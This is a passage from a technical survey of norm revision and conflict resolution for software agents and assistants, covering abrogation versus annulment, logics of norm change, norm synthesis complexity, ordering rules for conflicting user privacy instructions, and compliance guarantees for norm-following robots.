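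### Repeal for the future and annulment from the start

AGM also does not represent time, but the date a repeal takes effect matters once someone has broken the norm. Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which usually ends a norm from the moment of abrogation (*ex nunc*), from annulment, which cancels it from the start (*ex tunc*).

Suppose Mary's parents set a nine o'clock curfew on Monday, and the penalty for breaking it is losing her phone for the weekend. On Wednesday she comes home at 9:40. On Friday her parents withdraw the curfew.

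| Question asked on Saturday | After abrogation | After annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Does Mary have a curfew tonight? | No | No |
| Did she break a rule on Wednesday? | Yes | No |
| Does she lose her phone this weekend? | Yes | No |
| Did the rules as they stood on Wednesday make her late? | Yes | Yes |

As the last row shows, the program needs two timelines. One records when each version of the code existed, and the other records when each norm applies within a version. After an annulment, Saturday's version has no curfew for Wednesday, but Wednesday's version still has one. Without the older version, nobody could explain why Peter told Mary on Thursday that she would lose her phone.

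Governatori and Rotolo considered a simpler procedure that undoes every change back to the relevant date, makes the retroactive change there, and redoes the rest. They rejected it because it can produce two different codes for the same date and has no way to keep them separate. An instance-revising change has a similar gap, since it rewrites current duties but leaves recorded fines unchanged.

Real repeals can fall between the two patterns. In another example from Governatori and Rotolo, the law in 2006 counts anyone with an income below 5,000 euros as needy, and needy people may live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers may argue that a tenant with an income of 4,000 euros should keep the house, but she should not keep the label "needy", because it would now also entitle her to medical aid. The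 program has to cancel the old rule's direct effect, her status as needy, while preserving the indirect effect, her right to free housing.

In Part II of the same work, Governatori and Rotolo add both timelines to defeasible logic. Abrogation replaces a rule with a void one, which remains in the code but can't produce anything further, and earlier conclusions may carry over to later versions. Annulment removes the rule and must also trace what followed from it. Their worked example has four rules, which a family might fill in like this:

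1. If Mary comes home late, she has committed a violation.
2. If she commits a violation on a school night, she is banned from using her phone.
3. If she is banned from using her phone, it goes in the kitchen drawer.
4. If it is exam week, her phone goes in the kitchen drawer.

Mary has come home late on a school night in exam week, and her parents annul rule 1. The violation disappears because nothing supports it any more. Without a further step, the phone ban would remain, because rule 2 is still in force and its conditions held when the program applied it. The program therefore marks the violation as annulled and passes the mark along the chain, to the ban and then to the drawer. A marked conclusion doesn't carry over. Rule 4 doesn't depend on the violation, so it cancels the mark on the drawer. Mary is no longer banned from using her phone, but the phone stays in the drawer until her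 exams are over.

Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later took a more favorable view of simpler methods, finding that revising the list of rules directly can capture significant aspects of annulment and abrogation under some restrictions. An app that never makes retroactive changes could use a much simpler mechanism.

Annulment suits a norm that someone had no power to make, such as a curfew that an aunt typed in. Annulling a permission is more dangerous. If Mary's parents annul the permission that let her aunt see her location, the aunt's past look-ups become violations, even though she relied on the permission at the time. A program should at least list the actions that would become violations before it annuls a permission.

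### Measuring a change by the behaviour it allows

One can also describe a change without looking at the wording of the norms at all. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, start from a model M of everything that could happen in a system. A path is one possible course of events, and Viol(M, N) is the set of paths that violate at least one norm in the set N. Replacing N with N′ is a relaxation if fewer paths are violations, and a strengthening if more are:

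- Relaxation: Viol(M, N′) ⊂ Viol(M, N)
- Strengthening: Viol(M, N′) ⊃ Viol(M, N)

Every other replacement is called an alteration. For example, if two cars meet at a narrow stretch of road and the rule about which one waits is reversed, some behaviour becomes legal and other behaviour illegal.

Dell'Anna and colleagues' main example is a ten-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer also wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes, so obeying the norm makes the objective impossible to meet. They suggest relaxing the norm by applying the limit only in heavy traffic, raising it to 20 km/h, or ending it halfway along the road.

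All three changes allow more behaviour, but they differ in whether they solve the problem. At 20 km/h the journey takes 30 minutes. If the limit ends halfway, a driver spends 20 minutes on the first half and can finish in time by averaging 20 km/h on the second. If the limit applies only in heavy traffic, a car that meets heavy traffic the whole way still needs 40 minutes, so relaxing a norm can allow a better result without guaranteeing one. Cutting the fine to five euros, by contrast, doesn't change what counts as a violation and only makes drivers more willing to commit one.

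The definition also compares the parts of a norm, including its deadline. Dell'Anna and colleagues count a deadline that arrives more easily as a relaxation, because the norm ends sooner. This is right for a ban or for a duty to keep something up, such as driving slowly until the end of the road, but wrong for a duty to achieve something in time. For example, moving Mary's curfew from nine to eight makes the duty harder to meet.

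By this measure, dropping either of Ellen's rules is a relaxation, but neither result is more relaxed than the other. Dropping one rule allows the app to leave quiet mode off at night, and dropping the other allows alerts while quiet mode is on. Ellen can use the comparison to check that a change goes in the intended direction, but she still has to choose which rule to drop. The 2018 analysis is preliminary. It reports no experiments and assumes that the system detects every violation.

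### Proving what a new norm will do

In the logic of norm change by Knobbout and colleagues, a norm has the form (φ, +v, R). It marks every state where φ holds with a violation v, until someone performs one of the repair actions in R. In their example, a railway requires a travel subscription of anyone in the station:

n = (station, +v, {buy})

The formula [n]ψ means that ψ holds after the addition of n, and Do(α)ψ means that ψ holds after the action α. Three laws do most of the work:

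- [n]v ↔ (φ ∨ v)
- [n]Do(α)ψ ↔ Do(α)ψ, if α is a repair action
- [n]Do(α)ψ ↔ Do(α)[n]ψ, if it is not

To find out whether a traveller outside the station will be in violation if she enters, the program starts from [n]Do(enter)v. Entering is not a repair action, so this becomes Do(enter)[n]v, and then Do(enter)(station ∨ v). She will be in the station, so the answer is yes. If she buys a subscription before entering, the formula is [n]Do(buy)Do(enter)v. Buying is a repair action, so the program removes [n], and there is no violation. This rewriting always ends in a formula without norm changes, so a program can decide every question the logic can express.

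A traveller who is already inside when the railway adds the norm is immediately in violation. Knobbout and colleagues describe another kind of norm that avoids this. It takes effect only when someone performs a trigger action, such as entering without checking in, and lasts until a repair action, such as leaving, so people who entered before the change are not in violation. The choice between the two forms determines how a new norm treats people who are partway through an activity, which a designer might not notice from the wording alone.

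The order of additions can matter too. Suppose one norm makes being out after nine an offence, and another requires an apology from anyone who has committed an offence. If the family adds the offence norm first, a late child owes an apology. In the reverse order, there are no offences when the apology norm is added, and adding the offence norm later does not change its effect, so the child owes no apology. This is because an addition marks the existing states only once, whereas a stored rule, such as a derivation rule in eFLINT, applies again in every state.

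The logic has no operation for repealing a particular norm. A norm with −v in place of +v removes violation marks, but if two norms use the same mark, removing that mark cancels the effect of both. *Dynamic context logic and its application to norm change* covers adding and removing norms, including changes to the rules that classify things.

Whether a ban helps or harms can depend on what other agents are allowed to do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) treats a ban as removing an action and a grant as adding one. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank from a salon to Bob's room, and the tank moves only if both go the same way. Robot 1 can go left or right, but Robot 2 can only go left, which takes them across a warm balcony. If Robot 2 gains the action "right", they can reach Bob directly. Robot 1 can then lose the action "left" everywhere outside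 Bob's room, which keeps the tank off the balcony until after the delivery. With the ban alone, the robots would pull in opposite directions and Bob would get no oxygen.

An action update can also reveal information. In the extended version of the logic, agents know which actions they have, so a robot that gains an action only in certain places learns something about where it is. Likewise, in the birthday surprise example, if the app tells Peter that it may now withhold alerts whenever someone is planning a party for him, he can infer that someone is planning one.

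### Norms that vary by design

Some changes in what is required don't involve revising a norm, because the designer can plan for them. "Home by nine on school nights and by eleven at weekends" is one norm whose requirement depends on the day. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) handles such norms by having the system keep a normative state alongside the state of the world. One function determines which actions are forbidden in each combination of these states, and another updates the normative state as the world changes.

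Some objectives are out of reach for norms that have no memory of past events. For example, a producer can make one item at a time, and two customers keep asking for it. When both are waiting, a static norm, which depends only on the current state, can forbid the producer to serve the first customer, forbid it to serve the second, or forbid neither. Either ban leaves one customer with nothing forever. With no ban, the producer may serve the same customer every time. A norm that remembers whose turn it is solves the problem. A static norm would also be enough if the designer recorded the turn in the state of the world, but few systems record all the history that their norms might need.

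*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) models a norm as a small machine that reads the state of the world at each step and outputs the forbidden actions. In one example, an agent can interrupt another's rest by asking for work, and the goal is for every step of work to be followed by two steps of rest. The machine allows a request, forbids further requests for two steps, and then starts again.

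Alechina and colleagues also study objectives about what groups can achieve, such as that ambulances can exceed 20 miles per hour or that a group of delinquents cannot hold a road race. Forbidding everyone to drive fast would prevent the race but also slow the ambulances. They recommend that a program searching for a norm consider the old objectives together with the new one, so that it finds a ban on fast driving for the delinquents only.

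As with Artikis's layered protocols, a designer can check planned norms in advance, but they cover only what someone foresaw. Whether a designer plans the variations or revises the norms later, finding the right norm is much harder than checking a given one:

| Task | Worst-case difficulty | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Check the effect of given grants and bans | P-complete | Galimullin and colleagues |
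| Find grants and bans of limited size that reach a goal | NP-complete | Galimullin and colleagues |
| Find a static norm | NP-complete | Earlier work cited by Huang and colleagues |
| Find a norm with memory | EXPTIME-complete | Huang and colleagues |
| Find a norm with memory that gives a group an ability | Within 2-EXPTIME | Alechina and colleagues |
| Find a norm with memory that denies a group an ability | Within 3-EXPTIME | Alechina and colleagues |
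| Find which existing norms to remove | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Alechina and colleagues |

For a problem in P, solution time grows as a fixed power of the input size. For NP-complete problems, a program can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For problems in EXPTIME, the time can grow exponentially. In 2-EXPTIME, the exponent can itself grow exponentially, and 3-EXPTIME adds another level of exponential growth.

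Newcomers have the related problem of working out which norms are in force. Huang and colleagues found that a program can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norms whatever actions it takes. Checking whether the newcomer could recognise them by choosing the right actions is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take more than polynomial time.

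The rows of the table measure different things because the objectives differ in what they can express. In the language that Alechina and colleagues use, checking whether an objective holds is itself 2-EXPTIME-complete, so most of the computation for removing a norm comes from the objective rather than the repeal. That part stays manageable if the objective is short. The number of norms adds separate computation because their method tries every subset that the system could remove. A family with ten norms has 1,024 subsets to check, and an organisation with fifty has more than a quadrillion.

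## Settling conflicts between new and earlier instructions

People seldom cancel an instruction before giving one that contradicts it. Karli's assistant still has her instruction not to share her medical records, as well as her later ones about her husband and her children, and it has to work out which of the three applies to each request for information.

### Types of conflict and the usual priorities

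Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, adapt a classification that the legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1958. Two norms conflict if they give incompatible verdicts on the same act in a situation where both apply. The type depends on which acts each norm covers:

| Type | Acts covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Both norms cover the same acts | "You may share my prescriptions" and "Do not share my prescriptions" |
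| Indirect | One norm covers everything the other does, and more | "Do not share my medical records" and "You may tell my husband about my prescriptions" |
| Intersecting | The norms overlap, but each also covers acts outside the other | "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" |

In the last example, the conflict concerns only disclosures that would upset him.

Lawyers traditionally settle conflicts by preferring the later norm (*lex posterior*), the more specific norm (*lex specialis*) or the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*). These principles can lead to different results, as when a general instruction given today conflicts with a specific one given last year. Rank can't settle conflicts among Karli's instructions, because they all come from her. When several people give instructions, their rules of change must establish who outranks whom.

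In 2024, Olson and colleagues called specificity a red herring in resolving conflicts between norms. In their logic, a duty extends to more general acts, so anyone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection, while a ban extends to more specific acts. A cook told "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" can obey both by making something else, so there is no conflict to resolve, even though the ban seems to override the duty by being more specific. When two norms do contradict each other, the later one takes precedence. "You must help cook vegetables" makes an exception if it follows "Do not cook vegetables", but the ban cancels the duty if it comes second. Always favouring the more specific norm would give the same result in either order.

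This argument depends on how one understands permissions. In the 2024 logic, "You may share my records" doesn't imply that the assistant may share a particular record with a particular person. An assistant needs that implication to act on the permission, so the 2026 version includes it. With that implication, a narrow ban contradicts a broad permission, and under the 2026 rules the ban prevails whichever came first. Specificity therefore matters again, but only when the more specific instruction is a ban.

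People's instructions can also combine several kinds of conflict with duties that arise only after a violation, such as the geofence's duty to alert a parent. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025) write in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* that most formal systems do not model how these interact. Their calculus represents conflicts as arguments that attack one another, so a program can reason about the combinations.

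### Turning statements into norm frames

The calculus that Olson and colleagues published in 2026 turns each statement into a norm frame, a record with a context, a behaviour, an evaluation and a time stamp. Karli's statements become three frames:

| Frame | Context | Behaviour | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Any | The assistant shares a medical record of Karli's with anyone | Impermissible |
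| K2 | Someone is Karli's husband | The assistant tells him about a prescription of hers | Optional |
| K3 | Someone is Karli's child | The assistant tells the child about a health condition of hers | Obligatory |

"Husband" in K2 is a variable, not a name. If Karli divorces, the context no longer holds for her former husband, so he loses access without any edit to the frame. If she remarries, her new husband gains access, which she may not have intended.

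The program stores what Karli said separately from what it infers she believes. It infers from K1 that she would object if it told her mother about a prescription. This is only an estimate, because Karli may be happy for her mother to know but never have said so.

To compare two norms, the program checks whether one subsumes the other, meaning it covers every act the other covers. (One definition in the 2026 paper reverses this relation, but the proofs use it in this sense.) The program combines its background knowledge with the assumption that the assistant has performed the narrower act, then tests whether the broader description is true. For example, it can conclude that an assistant that reveals Karli has dementia has also shared a medical record, but only if its knowledge base lists a dementia diagnosis as a kind of medical record.

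A designer must also choose what the assistant assumes when Karli has said nothing relevant. Under prohibitive closure, everything is forbidden unless she has permitted it, while permissive closure allows everything she has not forbidden. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones such as sitting down.

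### What defeats a permission

The program uses norms only to check actions that it already plans to take, so it treats "obligatory" and "optional" alike, as permissions. Under prohibitive closure, an act is permissible if the user has stated a permission that applies in the current situation and covers the act, and no applicable prohibition defeats it. Let b be the act, B_p the behaviour in the permission and B_f the behaviour in the prohibition, and let X ⇒ Y mean that every act of type X is also of type Y. A prohibition defeats the permission in either of two cases:

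- The user stated the prohibition after the permission, and B_p ⇒ B_f. The prohibition is at least as broad as the permission and cancels all of it.
- b ⇒ B_f, but not B_p ⇒ B_f. The prohibition covers this act but not everything that the permission covers. The order makes no difference.

A permission can therefore override only a prohibition that is both earlier and at least as broad. The results for acts that both norms cover are:

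| How the norms compare | Ban first, permission second | Permission first, ban second |
|---|---|---|
| They cover the same acts | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The permission is narrower | Permitted | Forbidden |
| The ban is narrower | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| They partly overlap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), the dissertation behind this work, lists obligations and optional acts separately, which gives sixteen cases. The permission prevails in four of them.

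Under permissive closure, the rules start from prohibitions instead. A prohibition holds unless the user later states a permission that is no broader than the prohibition. The code printed in the dissertation omits a necessary check that the act in question falls under the later permission. Once Karli had let the assistant tell her husband about her prescriptions, this code would lift the whole ban, and the assistant could tell her mother about the dementia. Adding the missing check would fix the error.

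### Karli's instructions in two orders

Suppose Karli's husband asks the assistant what prescriptions she takes, and she gave her instructions in the original order. Under prohibitive closure, the assistant reasons as follows:

1. K2 applies, because he is her husband, and it covers the answer he wants.
2. K1 is the only prohibition. It came before K2, so it does not defeat K2 in the first way.
3. K1 covers everything that K2 covers, so it does not defeat K2 in the second way either.
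4. K2 stands, and the assistant answers.

Suppose Karli gives the instructions in reverse order: she begins with the duty to inform her children, then gives her husband his permission, and ends with the ban. K1 is then both later and broader than K2 and K3, so it cancels them.

| Request | Ban first | Ban last |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband asks about a prescription | Answer | Refuse |
| Her child asks about a health condition | Answer | Refuse |
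| Her husband asks about a health condition | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her mother asks about either | Refuse | Refuse |

If the ban came between the other two instructions, it would cancel only the earlier one. When it comes first, it changes nothing under prohibitive closure, because the assistant would have refused anyway.

Users need to take more care when lifting a narrow ban than when imposing a broad one. If Karli has told the assistant not to discuss her prescriptions with her husband and later says "You may share my medical records", the ban stays in force until she permits that specific disclosure. This errs on the side of privacy, but she may not realise that the assistant still won't discuss her prescriptions with him.

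The result can also depend on how the program stores part of an instruction. Suppose Mary says "Do not share my location while I'm at school" and later "You may share my location". If the program stores "at school" as context, both norms cover the same act, and the later permission overrides the ban, even while she is at school. If it stores the behaviour as "sharing her location from school", the ban covers a narrower act and stays in force. Mary cannot tell which version the program stored.

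### Repeating a ban erases its exceptions

After giving all three instructions in their original order, Karli might repeat, "Do not share my medical records," perhaps as a reminder to the assistant after reading about a data leak. The program creates a fourth frame, identical to K1 except for its time stamp. This frame is later and broader than K2 and K3, so it cancels both. Her husband and children lose their access, even though she only repeated the instruction to which K2 and K3 were exceptions.

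The rules can't distinguish a reminder from a change of mind. Ignoring repetitions would preserve Karli's exceptions, but then she couldn't end all sharing by restating the general rule. Always preferring the more specific norm would also fail, because it would protect her exceptions even from a general ban meant to revoke them. No fixed priority between these norms can be right every time, because the wording alone doesn't show what she wants.

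### The SocialBot experiment

Olson and colleagues built the prohibitive version into SocialBot, an assistant for a university's computer science department that runs in Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like and who it may share this with. When another user asks about those preferences, SocialBot checks whether it has permission to share them before it answers. If it doesn't, it replies "Sorry I can't say". If it has no relevant information, it says that it doesn't know. The difference between these replies can reveal that someone has a preference to hide.

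Natural conversations would take a long time to produce every combination of conflicts, so the researchers created 1,536 short dialogues and wrote the correct answers by hand. In each dialogue, a user states two preferences and two sharing norms, and then another user asks a question. In one, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is a refusal. The ban also covers soda, and the permission also covers people other than Socrates, so the norms intersect and the ban prevails.

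SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. The only baseline was random choice among five answers, which would get about 307 right. No language model or earlier method for resolving conflicts was tested.

The result is good evidence that the program implements its rules, but not that the rules match what people mean. Plato might well have intended to let even Socrates know about the juice, and the experiment did not check this with a real person in Plato's role. Each dialogue had only two norms, so the experiment also could not test a sequence as long as Karli's, or the repeated ban, which needs a ban, an exception and another ban. SocialBot forbids sharing by default, so the missing condition in the permissive rules could not affect its score.

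Obligations never prompt the assistant to act. Karli said that it *must* share her health conditions with her children, but K3 only lets it answer a child who asks. If she received a serious diagnosis and no child asked, the assistant wouldn't tell them. It also can't represent her later decision to make the disclosure optional, because it treats both the original requirement and the optional version as permission.

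The calculus works from one person's statements at a time. A hereditary illness also concerns Karli's sister, but the program cannot weigh the sister's wishes against Karli's. The program also needs background knowledge to recognise many conflicts. A prescription for insulin suggests diabetes, so telling Karli's husband about it may reveal a health condition. Without this background knowledge, the program will miss the conflict with a ban on discussing her conditions.

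### Curtailing one of the norms

*Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) describes an older method, curtailment, that changes the norms themselves. It resolves a conflict by narrowing one norm until it no longer overlaps the other.

In their example, an agent must place a sensor at a grid point where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 5 and 45, but a ban covers points where x is between 5 and 60 and y is between 15 and 40. If the obligation takes priority, the program makes one copy of the ban for each limit of the obligation and restricts each copy to points beyond that limit. The four copies cover the parts of the banned area where x < 10, x > 50, y < 5 and y > 45. The last two are empty because the ban never applied to those values of y. The ban then covers only a strip on either side of the area where the agent may place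 the sensor.

The same procedure works for Karli's ban. Suppose that it covers share(information, person) and that her permission covers the case where the information is a prescription and the person is her husband. Curtailment replaces the ban with two narrower ones:

- The assistant must not share information that isn't a prescription.
- The assistant must not share information with anyone who isn't her husband.

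Together they forbid everything except telling her husband about her prescriptions.

Designers write policies that determine which norm takes priority. A policy can favour the later norm or the one from the higher authority, and designers can limit it to certain conditions. If no policy covers a conflict, the algorithm curtails the new norm. Under that default, Karli's exception for her husband would disappear as soon as she stated it, because the old ban covers all of it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) also supports different policies. It treats norms as arguments and proves that the accepted norms always form an admissible set, meaning that they do not attack one another and together counter every attack from outside the set. Its most advanced variant includes curtailment.

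The choice of policies makes curtailment more flexible than the 2026 rules, but the edited norms are harder to maintain. If Karli withdraws her husband's permission, the program has to remove the exception it made to the ban. Vasconcelos and colleagues keep a history so that the program can return to the state before the permission and add all the later norms again. The 2026 calculus never edits a statement, so deleting K2 is enough.

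Curtailment can also produce many fragments. If a new norm has to give way to ten existing norms with three limits each, the program may split it into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fragments in the worst case. If the ten existing norms instead give way to a new norm with three limits, there are at most 30 fragments. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely because a new norm will rarely conflict with every stored norm.

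Under a policy that favours the later norm, repeating Karli's ban would reduce the scope of both her exceptions to nothing. The problem therefore comes from giving priority to later statements, not from how the 2026 calculus represents them.

### Choosing by the user's values

In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) tried to predict which of two conflicting agreements a person would want to keep. In one of their scenarios, a father wants his eight-year-old daughter to share her location with him when she is at the park, because she is going there alone for the first time. He also wants no location updates between three and five, when he has a meeting. If she arrives at four, the app has to violate one of his requests.

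Users divide a pie chart among five values to show how much each matters to them. They fill in a similar chart for each agreement, to show how far it supports each value. For every value, the program compares how far the two agreements are from the user's own profile:

prediction = |second agreement − user| − |first agreement − user|

A positive result favours the first agreement. The paper gives these profiles as an example:

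| Value | User | First agreement | Second agreement | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

(The paper prints 0.2 for safety, but the profiles give 0.1.) Friendship, privacy and safety favour the first agreement, and independence favours the second. The safety result is odd, because safety matters most to this user and the second agreement supports it more. The method counts this against the second agreement because 0.5 is further from 0.3 than 0.2 is. It measures how similar an agreement is to the user's priorities, which is different from how well it serves them.

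Kayal and colleagues tested the method online with 396 adults, who played either parents or eight-year-old children. Each participant created agreements for eight scenarios, arranged in pairs that were meant to conflict. This produced 1,067 conflicts, and participants used a slider to show which agreement they preferred. They chose the later agreement in 65.5% of conflicts, and the one that required sharing over the one that forbade it in 62.9%. The researchers then compared statistical models that used different information:

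| Information in the model | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Order of the agreements | 68.4% |
| Order and values | 75.1% |
| Order and whether each agreement required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

All the models allowed for differences between participants. Using values gave better predictions than using order alone, but values added only 0.3 percentage points when the model already included which agreement required sharing. Participants' own ratings of the agreements predicted no better than the group's average ratings, so an app might not need to ask each user to rate every agreement.

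The study gives some support to preferring later norms, but the 65.5% figure overstates it. The later agreement was always on the right of the slider, and the researchers counted exactly neutral answers as preferences for the later agreement. Participants were also responding to imagined family situations, and were paid one dollar.

Under the 2026 calculus, which request wins depends on how the program stores "at the park" and "between three and five". If it stores them as context, the father's requests cover the same act and the later one wins, which matches 65.5% of the participants' choices. If it stores them as part of the behaviour, the requests intersect and the ban always wins, which matches only 37.1%. The lower match doesn't make the calculus wrong for Karli, because the participants were asking for other people's locations, while she is protecting information about herself.

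### When the assistant should ask

Even the best of these models was wrong in more than a fifth of the conflicts, and Kayal and colleagues warn that users might not accept automatic decisions even if the predictions were accurate. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) point out in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that some choices, such as putting safety above a person's autonomy, also call for value judgements. An assistant that infers an answer in such a case makes that judgement for the user.

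The best time to ask is usually when someone states the new norm. Karli is present then and knows what she means, but she may be unreachable when her husband asks about a prescription. The assistant can compare what it may share before and after the new instruction. If Karli repeats her ban, this comparison shows that her husband and children would lose access, and the assistant can ask whether she wants that. If she doesn't want them to lose access, the assistant enters K2 and K3 again with new time stamps, so that the existing rules treat them as exceptions to the repeated ban.

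An agent using this approach needs to ask few questions. When a narrow permission follows a broad ban, the speaker is almost certainly making an exception, and asking about it would only annoy her. Participants in the focus groups on alignment dialogues found many of an agent's questions irritating. Asking is more useful when a broad ban would cancel earlier exceptions, or when norms partly overlap, as Plato's did.

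Until the assistant has an answer, it has to act on a provisional one. Withholding a prescription for an hour usually does little harm, whereas the assistant can't take back a disclosure. But if a paramedic asks whether Karli is allergic to penicillin, waiting may be more dangerous. A single default for all medical information would treat both requests alike, so Karli should be able to set a different default for emergencies. Asking her when she states a norm also can't catch conflicts that depend on later events, such as two duties that fall due at the same time.

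## Acting in line with a norm adopted a moment ago

A robot in a care home is helping a patient with her exercises. Her family has asked it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and her physician has asked it to hold a device whenever he says so. The robot's programmers did not know about either request. To comply, the robot must be able to change its behaviour to follow a new norm without anyone rewriting its program.

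The example comes from *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015), which presents a mechanism of this kind and proves what it can guarantee.

### Filtering an agent's choices and adding to them

The framework expresses norms in temporal logic, mostly as rules about a single step. If a condition holds now, the agent's next action must, or must not, be a particular one. With ○ for "at the next step", the two requests become:

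family ⇒ ○ done(leave)

requestHold ⇒ ○ done(hold)

The description of the agent has two parts. The function T gives the state that results from each action the agent can perform in each state. The decision mechanism, Dec, contains the steps the agent would choose without norms. Any kind of program can produce Dec, so designers could add the framework to different agent programming languages.

At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

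1. It discards every step in Dec that would violate a norm. If any remain, it takes one of them.
2. If none remain, it considers everything it is able to do, including a special action called *wait*, and takes any step that complies.
3. If no step complies, it stops.

Suppose the robot is about to count repetitions or fetch water when the family comes in. The norm requires it to leave, so the filter discards both actions. Leaving was not among the robot's own choices, but it is possible according to T, so the robot adds it. When the family stays away, the norm doesn't apply and the robot behaves as before. A change to the set of norms can take effect at the next step because the norms are separate from Dec.

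Waiting lets a step pass without changing the state of the world. The robot needs to wait when, for example, one norm forbids it to speak at the next step and another requires it to speak at the step after that.

The insertion rule does not rank compliant actions. If norms forbid both counting and fetching water, the robot may wait or switch off the lights. An earlier version of the framework inserted only actions that some norm could require. That was tidier, but it left the agent stuck when the norms forbade all its own choices and required nothing in their place. A designer using the newer rule would probably want the agent to try waiting first.

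### Why stopping is only weak compliance

Suppose the family walks in just as the physician asks for help. The robot is now required both to leave and to hold the device as its next action. It can perform only one action at a time, so no action meets both requirements and the robot stops.

An agent is weakly compliant if every step it takes, apart from stopping, satisfies the norms. The robot is weakly compliant, but the family finds it still in the room, and nobody is holding the physician's device. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore define strong compliance, which requires every step of every possible run to satisfy the norms, including any stops. Since the agent stops only when no compliant step exists, a strongly compliant agent never stops. It may still wait, but only when the norms allow it.

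A more recent guarantee for agents built on language models has the same gap as weak compliance. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that an execution complies with its constraints on the order of actions if it does not end in an error, so a user whose task ends in an error gets no guarantee.

### Conflicts and safe sets of norms

Three kinds of conflict can leave an agent without a compliant step:

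| Conflict | What the norms require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | An action the agent cannot perform | The robot must leave, but the door is locked |
| Prohibition | An action that another norm forbids | The robot must leave, but must not leave the patient alone |
| Obligation | Two actions at once | The robot must leave and must hold the device |

A state is in conflict only if every possible continuation leads to one of these problems. For example, a locked door would not create a conflict if the family would also accept the robot moving behind a curtain.

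The main theorem is that an agent strongly complies with a set of norms if and only if it can never reach a state that is in conflict. As long as the agent's state is not in conflict, some compliant step exists, and the filter or the insertion rule will find one. If the agent reaches a state in conflict, it has no compliant step, so it stops and violates a norm. A designer can therefore establish strong compliance over infinitely long runs just by checking that the agent can't reach a state in conflict.

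Some sets of norms, such as those that only prohibit actions, are safe for every agent. The agent can always comply by waiting, because the language has no way to forbid waiting. "Safe" here means only that the agent commits no violation. A robot that waits all day is safe in this sense, but it doesn't help the patient.

Obligations are also safe if the agent can perform the required action whenever a norm applies, and if no two of the norms can apply at once. The care robot's norms fail the second condition.

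The physician could avoid the conflict by asking the robot to hold the device before it next recharges. Norms of the form "do this before that" are safe too. The framework handles them with a marker, w, which means the agent has not yet done the first action. As long as w holds, the robot must not recharge. It can leave when the family arrives and hold the device later, but it also complies if it never recharges and never holds the device.

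Closing that loophole would require a norm that the robot must *eventually* hold the device. The language cannot express this norm because its rules concern single steps, and no single step violates a duty to do something eventually. The agent also checks only the next step. This saves computation, but the agent can end up in a conflict it could have avoided. The world in this model changes only through the agent's own actions, whereas real families can arrive unannounced. A proof of strong compliance for a real robot would therefore have to cover what other people might do.

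### Checks before accepting a norm

The theorem is a reason to check a new norm before adopting it. A full check would search every state the agent can reach, while a quicker one would test whether two obligations can apply at once. The family and the physician can be in the room together, so the robot could ask them, on the day they make their requests, which request should take priority.

*Run-time Injection of Norms in Simulated Smart Environments*, by Ribino, Lodato and colleagues, adds checks of this kind to MUSA, a system in which agents combine services to reach users' goals. The norms apply to goals instead of actions, so a ban on having lunch covers booking a restaurant, ordering a pizza and any other way of getting lunch that someone adds later.

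Each goal has a trigger, which determines when the system pursues it, and a final state. Permissions widen the trigger and prohibitions narrow it:

new trigger = (old trigger ∨ condition of the permission) ∧ ¬(condition of the prohibition)

In a simulated care home, lunch is at one o'clock. While the system is running, the manager adds a norm that guests who have exercised may eat earlier. Paul has been jogging, so the system lets him into the restaurant at noon, but Maria has to wait. Later the home admits its first diabetic guest, Mark, and the manager adds a norm that diabetic guests may not eat lunch before taking insulin. At one o'clock, the system keeps Mark out until he has taken his insulin.

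MUSA looks for three problems:

| Problem | When the system checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The norm's condition is a contradiction and can never be true | Before accepting the norm | Sends it for revision |
| Reaching the goal would always violate the norm | Before accepting the norm | Sends it for revision |
| Two norms give different statuses to the same thing, and both apply now | When the situation arises | Notifies the manager, then applies the later norm |

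The third problem occurs when a diabetic guest exercises and then comes to lunch without having taken insulin. The ban on eating without insulin is the later norm, so the system refuses him. If the manager had added the two norms in the opposite order, the default would have let him eat. The formula for the trigger would have refused him in either order, because a prohibition restricts what a permission allows. The danger arises because the system deletes the older norm before it applies the formula.

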